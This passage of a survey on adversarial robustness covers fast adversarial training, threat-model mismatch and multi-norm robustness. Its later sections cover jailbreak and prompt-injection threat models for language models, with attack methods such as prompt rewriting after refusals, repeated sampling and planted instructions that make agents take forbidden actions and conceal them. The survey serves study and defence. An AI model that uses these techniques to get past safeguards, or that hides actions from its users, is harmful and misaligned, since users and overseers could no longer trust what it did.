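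Using a one-step attack, Wong and colleagues trained a network to 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in six minutes, while the original PGD training took about 80 hours. Most of that difference came from general techniques for training networks quickly. When they applied the same techniques to PGD training, it reached 45% in 17 minutes, so the one-step attack itself sped up training by less than a factor of three.

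One-step training can also fail suddenly, a problem Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes a run in which accuracy under PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. The network still resisted the one-step attack, so the training loss did not reveal the failure. A closer look at such a collapse showed clean accuracy rising from 73% to 80% while accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%.

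Training had made the network's gradients misleading to the one-step attack, a form of gradient masking. Before the collapse, the one-step attack and PGD changed the image in similar directions. Afterwards the directions were unrelated, and the network was in effect training on harmless changes. The risk of collapse depends on the perturbation budget. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), plain one-step training gave 75% robust accuracy at 2/255 and 62% at 4/255, but 0% at 8/255.

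Many methods are meant to prevent the collapse. Pan and Yao compared over twenty low-compute training methods using the same network design, training schedule and data. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD | 44.3% | 6,954 s |
| Multi-step PGD, averaged parameters | 50.5% | 7,027 s |
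| NuAT (one step) | 50.1% | 2,937 s |
| LIET (one step) | 50.0% | 2,605 s |
| FGSM-RS-CS (one step) | 48.6% | 1,824 s |
| FGSM-RS (one step, random start) | 43.1% | 1,902 s |

The best one-step methods nearly match multi-step training and take about 40% as long. Averaging the parameters over the course of training adds about six points to the multi-step result and takes almost no extra time.

The methods that need less computation are less dependable, though. The results of FGSM-RS, the random-start method, had a standard deviation of more than five points between runs. NuAT, the most robust one-step method on CIFAR-10, fell to 14% on CIFAR-100, where multi-step training with averaging reached 27%.

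Pan used averaged parameters to recover from collapses. The program tests the network with PGD after each epoch and replaces the parameters with their running average if accuracy has dropped more than 8 percentage points below its best. Training reached 50.45% robust accuracy in 1.05 hours, while multi-step training took about two hours. Two of four runs collapsed without the resets, and none of four collapsed with them, but four runs are too few to rule out a high failure rate. In one run, a threshold of 10 points triggered the reset an epoch too late, and robust accuracy ended at 8%.

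### Updating fewer parameters

A developer can also start from a network that someone else has already trained. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* runs one epoch of adversarial training on such a network to find the parameters with the largest gradients, then updates only those. On one large network, updating 3.6% of the parameters gave 41.6% robust accuracy, compared with 41.2% from updating all of them, but clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower. On two other networks, updating all the parameters gave better robust accuracy.

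Memory use fell from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB, but training still took 4.8 hours because the program attacks every image and calculates every gradient before discarding most of them.

### The cost of each prediction

Training happens once, but the computation for a prediction is repeated for every input and determines whether a defence can meet a response-time limit. Adversarial training changes a network's parameters without adding any steps to prediction, so the trained network runs as fast as an ordinary network of the same design, whether its training used one attack step or ten.

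Suppose a network takes 5 milliseconds per image and the system has to answer within 50 milliseconds. Adversarial training leaves the time at 5 milliseconds. Randomised smoothing with 100 noisy copies of each image would take 500 milliseconds if the network processed them one after another. Extra hardware could process the copies in parallel and meet the limit, but each answer would still take 100 times as much computation.

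Larger networks tend to be more robust, but they can also take longer to make predictions. According to the scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues, a network half the size of the most training-efficient one can reach the same loss with about 10% more training computation.

For training on 500 million images at 27 forward passes each, the extra 10% equals 1.35 billion forward passes of the larger network. The smaller network saves about half a pass per prediction, so it makes up for the extra training computation after about 2.7 billion predictions. If response time is the limit, the smaller network may be worth the extra training from the start.

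## What happens when an attack falls outside the threat model?

A robustness figure applies only to the attacker described in its threat model, and a real attacker may differ. In the smallest mismatch, the attacker uses a different budget under the same norm. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a separate CIFAR-10 network at each of five ℓ∞ budgets, then tested every network at all five with a 20-step PGD attack. The last two rows of the table are for a single network they designed to cover the whole range.

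| Network | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Trained at 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| Trained at 2/255 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| Trained at 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| Trained at 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |
| Conditional, told the test budget | 93.9% | 87.5% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% |
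| Conditional, always set to 8/255 | 87.4% | 83.7% | 79.6% | 69.8% | 45.2% |

Among the separately trained networks, the one trained at the test budget does best in every column except 4/255, where it is 0.2 points behind. Guessing the budget too low is worse than guessing it too high. Against attacks of 2/255, the network trained at 8/255 scores about 3 points below the one trained at 2/255, but against attacks of 8/255, the network trained at 2/255 scores 14 points below the one trained at 8/255. However, training at 8/255 also lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 11 points.

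Hou and Liu's threat-conditional network takes the budget as a second input. A small added network turns the budget into a scale and a shift for each channel, which is a set of values that a layer computes with the same filter. The layer's output $h$ then becomes

$$h'=\big(1+\Gamma(\epsilon)\big)\odot h+B(\epsilon),$$

where $\Gamma$ sets the scale, $B$ is the shift, and $\odot$ means multiplying channel by channel. In one layer the scale factor falls from about 1.07 at a budget of zero to 1.04 at 8/255, which slightly weakens the layer's response. All the other parameters are the same at every budget. For training, the developer draws budgets at random, with zero more likely than the others, attacks the images within each budget and gives the network the same number.

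This design adds 4.6% more parameters and less than 0.1% more computation per prediction. Its accuracy averaged 74.7% over the five budgets, slightly above the 74.0% from using the right specialist for each budget, which would require storing five networks. It did worse on Tiny ImageNet, where the larger of two conditional networks had 21.8% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for the specialist.

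The network reaches 74.7% only if it is told how strong the attack is, and attackers don't disclose that. If the operator sets the level to zero and the attacker uses 8/255, accuracy is 11.7%. Always setting it to 8/255 gives the results in the last row of the table, which average 73.1%. That still beats ordinary adversarial training at 8/255, by about 3 points on unaltered images and 2 under the strongest attack. But no single setting gives both 93.9% on unaltered images and 45.2% under attack at 8/255.

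An operator can sometimes infer the level from circumstances, for example by using a stricter setting for images uploaded by strangers than for images from the company's own cameras. The system could also estimate the level from each input, but then the attacker can try to fool the estimator as well as the classifier. Hou and Liu leave this problem to future work.

Budget mismatch also affects comparisons between defences. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) varied the ℓ2 budget for 20 CIFAR-10 defences, and 17 of them moved by at least five places in the ranking. The paper proposes ranking defences by the area under the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget, relative to an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real one. This removes the need to pick a budget, but the area extends to the budget at which even the imaginary model fails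 on every image. Changes that large may well alter the true label, so the measure can reward a defence for keeping its prediction when the correct label has changed.

### Two kinds of change at once

A network trained under one norm usually does worse under others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models under several norms and found that their average robustness was 12.3 points below their ℓ∞ figures, and 23.5 points below under the worst norm. Models trained for ℓ∞ were consistently weakest against ℓ1 attacks.

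In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that for some tasks, training against every kind of change cannot work. They used the task from Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature of +1 or −1 and 10,000 weak features with means of 0.03 or −0.03.

The ℓ∞ attacker in that task, with a budget of 0.06, can reverse only the weak features. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can hardly change the sum of the weak ones, which typically has a magnitude of about 300. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore has 95% accuracy against the ℓ∞ attacker and 0% against the ℓ1 attacker. One that averages the weak features has about 0.1% accuracy against the ℓ∞ attacker and about 99.9% against the ℓ1 attacker.

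No classifier can be robust to both attackers. Take an input with label +1 whose weak features the ℓ∞ attacker has reversed, and an input with label −1 whose strong feature the ℓ1 attacker has reversed. In both cases the strong feature is +1 with 95% probability and the weak features have means of −0.03. The two inputs follow the same distribution, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Averaged over the two attackers, the error rate is therefore at least 50%, no better than that of a classifier that ignores its input. Tramèr and Boneh proved a nearly identical result for ℓ∞ noise combined with small rotations and shifts.

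Results on real images are less extreme. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks against an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, an ℓ1 budget of 2000/255 (about 7.8), or both. When training against both, they used the more damaging of the two attacks on each image. Union accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every kind of attack.

| Trained against | ℓ∞ accuracy | Union accuracy |
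|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 71.0% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 53.4% | 53.1% |
| Both | at least 61.1% | 61.1% |

The ℓ1 specialist had 66.2% accuracy against ℓ1 attacks, so a joint network could have reached a union accuracy of 66.2% if training against the different attacks involved no conflict. The measured union accuracy was about 5 points lower. Joint training is clearly worthwhile against an attacker who can choose the attack, but the compute it requires grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

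On MNIST, joint training against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks failed because the network's first layer learned to ignore any pixel below a threshold. This blocks an ℓ∞ attacker, who can't raise a black pixel past the threshold. An ℓ1 attacker can push a few pixels over it, but the gradient is zero until those pixels cross it, so the gradient attacks used in training didn't find these changes. This gradient masking made the network seem robust to all three attacks, but attacks that don't use gradients cut its accuracy to about 50%.

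Union accuracy also assumes that the attacker uses one kind of change per image. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker split the perturbation budget between two kinds, for instance by rotating an image half as far as allowed and adding half the allowed noise. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained on both kinds of change, this lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing ℓ1 and ℓ∞ noise helped the attacker much less, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh also proved that mixing two norms gives no advantage against a linear classifier.

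Progress since then has been modest. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which sends each input to specialised parts of a network, reports a union accuracy of 18.2% on CIFAR-100 across ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, compared with 15.9% for the better of two earlier methods.

The conflict is sharper between small noise and changes of colour. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) reports that on CIFAR-100, one existing method for several kinds of attack had 25.5% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but only 2.9% under a colour attack, while another had 4.7% and 30.3%. The paper attributes this conflict to the network's gradients. Suppose that to tell two classes apart, a network's output must change by 1 when the input changes by (0.6, 0.8). The shortest gradient that achieves this is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. If the first coordinate is a colour shift that the network must ignore, the gradient has to be (0, 1.25). This gradient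 is 25% longer, so a small ℓ2 change can change the output 25% more.

The conflict between attack types may be stronger in one direction than the other. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, a 2025 paper on training against 21 attacks, found that training on norm-bounded noise improved robustness to most changes that keep an image's meaning, such as changes of colour, but training on most of those changes reduced robustness to noise.

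Xie and colleagues try to avoid the conflict by having a small classifier guess the kind of attack and send the image to a matching part of the network. This gave 13.6% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and 37.4% under the colour attack. These accuracies are more balanced, but the ℓ∞ figure is about half what training for ℓ∞ alone achieves. An attacker may also be able to make the small classifier send an image to the wrong part, which is the same difficulty that an estimator of the attack's strength raises.

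### Changes that nobody foresaw

A developer can't train on an attack that nobody has invented yet. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked when robustness to a known source threat model $S$ carries over to a larger, unknown target $T$ that includes it. Let $L_S$ and $L_T$ be the average worst-case losses under the two, and let $h(x)$ be the features that a network computes before its final classification step. They proved that

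$$L_T-L_S\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T),\qquad V(h,T)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Big].$$

The variation $V(h,T)$ is the largest distance between the features of any two versions of an input that $T$ permits, averaged over inputs. The constants $\sigma$ and $\rho$ limit how fast the classification step and the loss can change. The worst input in $T$ and the worst input in $S$ both belong to $T$, so on average their features differ by at most $V(h,T)$ and their losses by at most $\rho\sigma V(h,T)$.

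The developer can't calculate $V(h,T)$ without knowing $T$, so the bound is useful only if low variation under $S$ guarantees low variation under $T$. This holds for linear features, whose variation exactly doubles if $T$ has the same ℓ2 norm as $S$ and twice the budget. The guarantee can fail completely for nonlinear features. The rounding classifier for inputs made of +1s and −1s has zero variation at any ℓ∞ budget below 1, but at 1.1 an attacker can reverse every feature, which the developer could not predict from measurements at 0.9.

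Even so, penalising variation under the known attack seems to help in practice. For a CIFAR-10 network trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the penalty raised union accuracy from 2.5% to 12.6% across the original attack, larger ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets, slight warping and recolouring. Accuracy against the original attack hardly changed, but clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 72.9%, a large loss given that the network still fails on about seven images out of eight under at least one of these attacks.

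In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built attacks that warp an image or cover it with simulated fog, snow or striped noise. The snow attack, for example, searches for the snowflake brightness and direction that do the most damage. They scored 48 adversarially trained networks on a scale where 100 is the best result from training on the test attack itself. As the ℓ∞ training budget rose from 4/255 to 32/255, the average score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72 to 88, while the score against six unforeseen attacks fell from 42 to 32. An ordinary network scored 14 against the unforeseen attacks. Training at a small budget therefore gave some robustness to unforeseen attacks, but raising the budget eventually reduced it.

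In 2023, *MultiRobustBench* tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, and all of them did worse than random guessing in the worst case. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results. A CIFAR-10 network trained only for ℓ∞ had an average accuracy of 48.7% over 12 attacks, but it classified only 1.3% of images correctly under all 12 (its union accuracy). Several penalties for unstable outputs raised the union accuracy to 8.4% at best, which is still below the 10% a classifier would score by giving every image the same label.

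Union accuracy is the right figure for an attacker who has all 12 attacks and can tell which one works on each image, while average accuracy is more informative about an attacker who knows only one. These benchmarks become less informative with age, because an attack is no longer unforeseen once developers can download it. Kang and colleagues advise against training on theirs for this reason.

An unforeseen attack may also be a new kind of activity rather than a new way to disguise an old one. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) studies network intrusion detectors. Zaro originally planned to use altered versions of known attacks as stand-ins for new ones, and to check them against a few unfamiliar attacks. The stand-ins failed the check, so Zaro made that failure the subject of the paper.

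For the four detectors Zaro tested, robustness to small changes was a poor guide to how they handled unfamiliar attacks. Set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless traffic, they caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of known attacks even after the strongest alterations in the main test. Zaro then retrained them with one family of attacks left out, such as password guessing or port scanning, and tested them on that family. Average detection fell to 76.2% for the best detector and to 40.2%, 25.8% and 22.8% for the others. The two best detectors both caught about 99.7% of altered attacks, but one caught nearly twice as many unfamiliar attacks as the other. Six families are a small sample, though every detector also had a gap on a second dataset.

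### Specialise, spread or update?

A developer who knows which attacks to expect should train against those alone. In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 results, a network trained only against ℓ∞ noise has 71.0% accuracy against attackers limited to ℓ∞ noise, but 16.4% against attackers who can use whichever of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 works better. A network trained against both types has at least 61.1% accuracy against either group. The ℓ∞-only network therefore has higher overall accuracy only if more than about 82% of attacks come from the ℓ∞-limited group. Attackers also respond to the defence, so a share measured before deployment may not last.

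Another option is a dynamic model, which changes every time it runs. Ian Goodfellow proposed this in 2019 as a direction for research. Robust accuracy is calculated as if inputs were independent, but an attacker who finds one error in a fixed model can submit the same input repeatedly and succeed every time, even if the model is 99% accurate. If the errors changed between runs, a past success would help the attacker much less. Changing the model doesn't remove the errors, though, so an attacker is still more likely to succeed with more attempts, as with the malware filter.

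*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tested early defences of a related kind, which run an optimisation for each input, for example to clean it up or adjust the network. None was significantly more robust than a fixed model. Some weakened the model they were meant to protect, and the defences also slowed prediction. These results give little reason for optimism about these designs, but they don't settle whether Goodfellow's idea can work, because a defence could make errors harder to repeat without raising robust accuracy.

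Developers can also update a model after a new attack appears. Dai and colleagues (2025) set two limits on the model's loss. The looser limit applies to a new attack during a grace period after its discovery. Once the grace period ends, the model must meet the stricter limit against every attack known so far. Retraining from scratch takes too long if the grace period is short, so they fine-tune the existing model by training it for a few more passes through the data.

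The main obstacle is that fine-tuning on a new attack can undo robustness to earlier ones. One experiment started with a CIFAR-10 network trained for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, then fine-tuned it for slight warping, ℓ∞ noise and recolouring, in that order. Fine-tuning only on the warping attack reduced accuracy under the ℓ2 attack from 69.7% to 45.5%. Fine-tuning next on ℓ∞ noise reduced accuracy under warping from 54.5% to 11.2%. After all three updates, the union accuracy, which is the share of images classified correctly under all four attacks, was 2.5%.

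Two changes prevented most of this loss. One was to keep training on the old attacks, choosing more often those that currently caused more errors. The other was to penalize the distance between the network's scores for an altered image and its scores for the original. The table compares the result with training from scratch on all four attacks.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Union accuracy | Training time |
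|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, old attacks and penalty | 87.6% | 34.9% | 26.9 hours in total |
| From scratch, worst attack for each image | 84.3% | 37.4% | 61.1 hours |
| From scratch, one random attack per batch | 86.3% | 30.8% | 13.2 hours |

Of the 26.9 hours, the initial training took 17.2 and each update took about three. A developer who retrained from scratch after every discovery would have to repeat the full training each time. But on CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch gave better results than fine-tuning, so the faster method can produce a weaker model. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) tries to preserve robustness to earlier attacks by assigning different attacks to different specialised parts of the network, but describes forgetting as a continuing obstacle.

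A similar argument supports updating the defences of language models. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) points out that a fixed defence doesn't improve as an attacker learns from every failed jailbreak (a prompt meant to get a language model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse). *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updated one filter on ten kinds of jailbreak in turn and reports that the filter blocked 100% of each. It also concludes that the filter still blocked the earlier kinds after learning new ones. But the test after each update used the kind of jailbreak the filter had just learned, so the 100% result shows that the filter can learn to block new attacks but doesn't show whether it still blocks old ones.

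Updating also requires the defender to notice an attack and collect or reproduce enough examples to train on. Until then, the attacker faces the old model. Apruzzese and colleagues warned that a successful attack may look like an ordinary mistake, in which case the grace period never starts. If the examples come from live traffic, attackers can supply some of them. *RAMP* exploited this kind of regular update to plant a trigger in malware detectors, so a developer who adds updates to a defence also has to include attacker control of training data in the threat model.

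## What can bound an attacker of a language model?

A threat model for an image classifier has to limit how much an attacker can change an image, because a large enough change also changes the right answer. If an attacker turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, "dog" is the correct answer. With a jailbreak, there is no original input that determines the right answer. A developer who doesn't want a model to explain how to build a bomb doesn't want it to do so in answer to any prompt. A successful prompt that shares no words with the obvious request is as bad as one that differs from it by a letter, so a limit on distance would only exclude attacks that matter.

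Attacks on language models are also harder to score. A program can count a classifier's wrong labels, but somebody has to read the output of a jailbreak attempt and decide whether it is harmful.

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the move from classifiers to large language models (LLMs) has made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Two of its four authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had helped break many of the image defences described earlier.

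Harm has no formal definition, which makes a successful attack on a language model hard to define. Even an output that everyone considers harmful may reveal no weakness, for example if the attacker supplied the text and asked the model to repeat it. No loss function expresses harm, so automated attacks optimize a substitute, such as the probability that the reply opens by agreeing to help. Text also changes in discrete steps, one word or character at a time, so the gradient is a poor guide to which changes will make an attack stronger. Without a reliable way to find the worst prompt, a defender can't train the model against it.

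Researchers usually ask another language model to judge the replies, and the choice of judge can determine the measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models. Translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a check for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. In 31 of 50 replies that the researchers reviewed, the model had just translated the request back into English.

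Better judges still make mistakes. For *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2025), Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues labelled 2,000 replies by hand and compared their labels with those of several judges. The judge they used for their experiments missed 18% of the successes and counted 4% of the failures as successes. If those rates held for an attack that actually succeeds 1% of the time, the measured success rate would be nearly 5%, and most of the counted successes would be false. Rando and colleagues add that a defence can look nearly perfect if its output filter resembles the judge, because both will miss the same harmful replies.

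Rando and colleagues also discuss several objections. Some researchers think the field is finally facing real security problems after years of toy ones. Others expect jailbreaks to be easier to stop than adversarial images, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so it is hard to define which outputs the model must avoid, let alone test whether it avoids them. Another objection is that layers of safeguards will make failures rare enough. They concede that such systems protect users, but point out that outsiders can't properly test a complicated and secret system.

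The best-supported objection is that newer models are harder to attack. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, tried 7,826 harmful requests on three recent Anthropic models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1), and a panel of five judge models re-examined every apparent success. Attacks that disguised the request with a fixed template succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, in roughly 50,000 attempts per model. But attacks in which another model rewrote the prompt after each refusal still worked, usually within one or two rewrites. These results fit the view of Rando and colleagues that progress has been mainly in average-case rather than worst-case security. Their title seems too strong, though, because their argument shows more convincingly that progress is hard to measure than that there has been none.

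They recommend that scientific work study narrow, formal problems, as image research did with norm budgets. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, a position paper from February 2025, had already recommended much the same thing.

### Where distance still makes sense

In some text tasks the right answer does depend on the original. A news classifier should file an article under "sport" whether or not it contains a typo. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, measure changes to text by the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. With a budget of $k$ edits, a classifier is robust on a text $S$ with true label $y$ if

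$$f(S')_y-\max_{\hat y\neq y} f(S')_{\hat y}>0\quad\text{for every } S' \text{ with } d_{\mathrm{Lev}}(S,S')\le k,$$

where $f(S')_y$ is the score for label $y$ on the altered text $S'$. In words, the right label has to stay ahead of every other label on all texts within $k$ edits.

The proof method limits how much each edit can change the scores, much as some image certificates do for pixel changes. On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, it certified 38.80% of texts against one edit and 13.93% against two. An attacker limited to two typos is weak, and the method applies to small convolutional classifiers, not to large language models.

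Edit distance is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Changing one letter turns "the drug is now safe" into "the drug is not safe", while a faithful paraphrase might take fifty edits. Any budget large enough to allow the paraphrase also allows the reversal. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the same problem with a goldfinch and a pineapple. Restricting the attacker to synonyms helps, but *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) warns that even a synonym can change the meaning, because a word's meaning depends on context. People who checked such swaps found that the label usually stayed correct.

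Another option is to measure distance in meaning. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the distance depends on the angle between the two lists. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) points out that this distance also depends on which model produces the numbers. Two studies with the same budget of 0.1 may therefore permit different changes if they use different models.

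Some researchers have tried to apply edit budgets to jailbreaks. The defence SmoothLLM randomly alters characters in several copies of the prompt and combines the model's replies. Its guarantee assumes that a jailbreak always stops working once $k$ or more characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this rarely holds, because the jailbreak's success rate falls gradually as more characters change, and instead assumes that the altered jailbreak fails with high probability. The threshold $k$ describes how fragile the jailbreak must be for the guarantee to apply and does not limit what the attacker may write.

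*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker's changes with an ℓ0 budget on the part of the input that the attacker can alter. Its defence cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. The defence is useful against attacks that add strange strings to a request, but a proof that a refusal survives a few replaced words doesn't cover a request that the attacker has rewritten from scratch.

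### A limit on how strange the prompt looks

Boreiko and colleagues drop the original prompt altogether and limit a property of the new one: how likely its words are to occur next to each other in ordinary text. Their model counts pairs of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and online discussions. The probability of a token $w_n$ after $w_{n-1}$ is the number of times the pair occurs divided by the number of times $w_{n-1}$ occurs:

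$$P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})=\frac{C(w_{n-1},w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}.$$

They add one to the count of every pair, so that pairs missing from the data don't get a probability of zero. They then calculate the perplexity of each run of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}.$$

A high perplexity means that the pairs are rare. The attacker has to keep it below 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of ordinary text meets. This is a generous limit. Suppose a common pair has a probability of one in a hundred and a strange pair one in a hundred million. A run with three strange pairs has a perplexity of about 37,300 and just passes, while a fourth would raise it to about 268,000.

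The rest of the threat model is more conventional. The attacker knows the model and its parameters, sends one message and gets one reply. The attacker can't remove the developer's standing instructions or write the start of the model's answer. Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks on ten open models with 300 harmful requests, first without the perplexity limit and then with each attack adapted to it.

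| Type of attack | Average success, no limit | Average success within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random search over added tokens (PRS) | 89% | 82% |
| Gradient-guided search over added tokens (GCG) | 28% | 24% |
| Evolutionary search for fluent text (AutoDAN) | 22% | 19% |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 13% | 13% |
| Step-by-step search for likely tokens (BEAST) | 10% | 10% |

The two attacks that search over added tokens almost never passed the filter in their original form. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that the limit defeats the strongest attack, when it only lowers that attack's success rate from 89% to 82%. Such mistakes are common with language models, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes the adaptive attacks that overcame twelve defences. The limit's effect also varied between models. It lowered PRS's success rate from 82% to 63% on Llama2-7b but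 only from 97% to 96% on the newer Llama3.1-8b.

A stricter threshold would limit the attacker more. When the threshold was set to pass 95% of ordinary text, PRS had difficulty exceeding a 25% success rate on Llama2-7b in a test with 50 requests. But the filter would then reject 5% of ordinary text, and the text counted as ordinary is mostly English. Even at the generous threshold, the filter rejected 0.3% of the test requests in English, 29% of those in German and 69% of those in Finnish, though none in Chinese or Korean.

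The limit is useful for comparing attacks because it is the same for every target model, anyone can check it by looking up counts in a table, and it excludes much of the gibberish that early automated attacks relied on. A limit based on the target model's own perplexity would lose these advantages. It also gave no extra protection in a test on Llama2-7b, where PRS succeeded just as often but needed more computation.

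But a fluency limit restricts only the form of a prompt. An attacker who persuades the model with well-written sentences can stay far below the threshold, which is presumably why the limit had no effect on PAIR's average success. PAIR was weak in Boreiko and colleagues' tests, but the models were small and most are now old. In AI4I's tests of recent models, nearly all the confirmed successes came from attacks that, like PAIR, rewrite the prompt after a refusal. A fluency limit would probably exclude few of these attacks. Limiting how often the attacker may try again would address them more directly.

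### Turns and queries

The operator of a language model decides how attackers can reach it, but can't choose what they write. A threat model can use the limits on access as bounds.

One such limit is the number of turns. In a single-turn attack, the attacker sends one message. With more turns, the attacker can build up a request gradually and respond to the model's replies. Limiting turns doesn't by itself limit queries, because an attacker may try several versions of a message before moving on. *Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (2026) therefore counts the queries at every turn. An attack with five turns and up to ten tries at each can use 50 queries, though the final conversation shows only five of the attacker's messages. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that one multi-turn attack may outperform another only because it had a larger search budget.

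Testing a model against attackers limited to a single turn isn't enough to show how it handles attackers who get several, or the reverse. Anthropic tests its models in both settings. It found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns.

The number of replies can matter even when the prompt never changes. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old model, without disguising them, so the edit distance was zero. On a single try, none of their three judges counted a success. When they sent each request 100 times at a common default level of randomness, the refusal-phrase check counted at least one success for every request, and the language-model judge did so for half of them.

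The 50% success rate may be too high, because taking the best of 100 replies also gives the judge 100 chances to make a mistake. If its mistakes were independent, counting 0.7% of replies as successes by mistake would produce a 50% success rate. Some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Even so, one refusal is weak evidence that a model will refuse again.

Unequal limits on replies can also distort comparisons between attacks. On Vicuna, another older model, an attack that rewrites the request beat one that wraps it in fiction by 32 percentage points. But the rewriting attack could collect up to 25 replies, and the fiction attack only one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most five replies, the rewriting attack fell 50 points behind. They also cut the rewriting attack's parallel searches from five to one, so the number of replies may not explain the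 whole reversal.

An attacker's success rate over many attempts can't be calculated from the rate for one attempt alone. VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, including a test in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without added safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the total would have reached 98% after only 20, so some targets were evidently much harder than others. In a restricted coding environment, the same kind of attack failed on all 200 attempts.

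### Control over part of the input

That test involved prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. This naturally bounds the threat model, because the attacker controls only some of the input. The planted text can be long and needn't resemble what it replaces, as Maloyan notes, but the attacker can't change the user's own request.

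Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a public competition that limited participants to controlling a fixed portion of one outside source, after which the agent had one turn to act. In most of the 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, such as marking an important email as read. Such an action is much easier to define than harmful text. In nearly all the scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent's final reply also concealed what had happened.

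The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts. Newer models may do better. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that hosted the competition.

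Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers would often have to discover these details. But the success rates include everyone's failed experiments, so a skilled attacker with the same information could do considerably better. The competition also excluded attackers who adapt over several turns.

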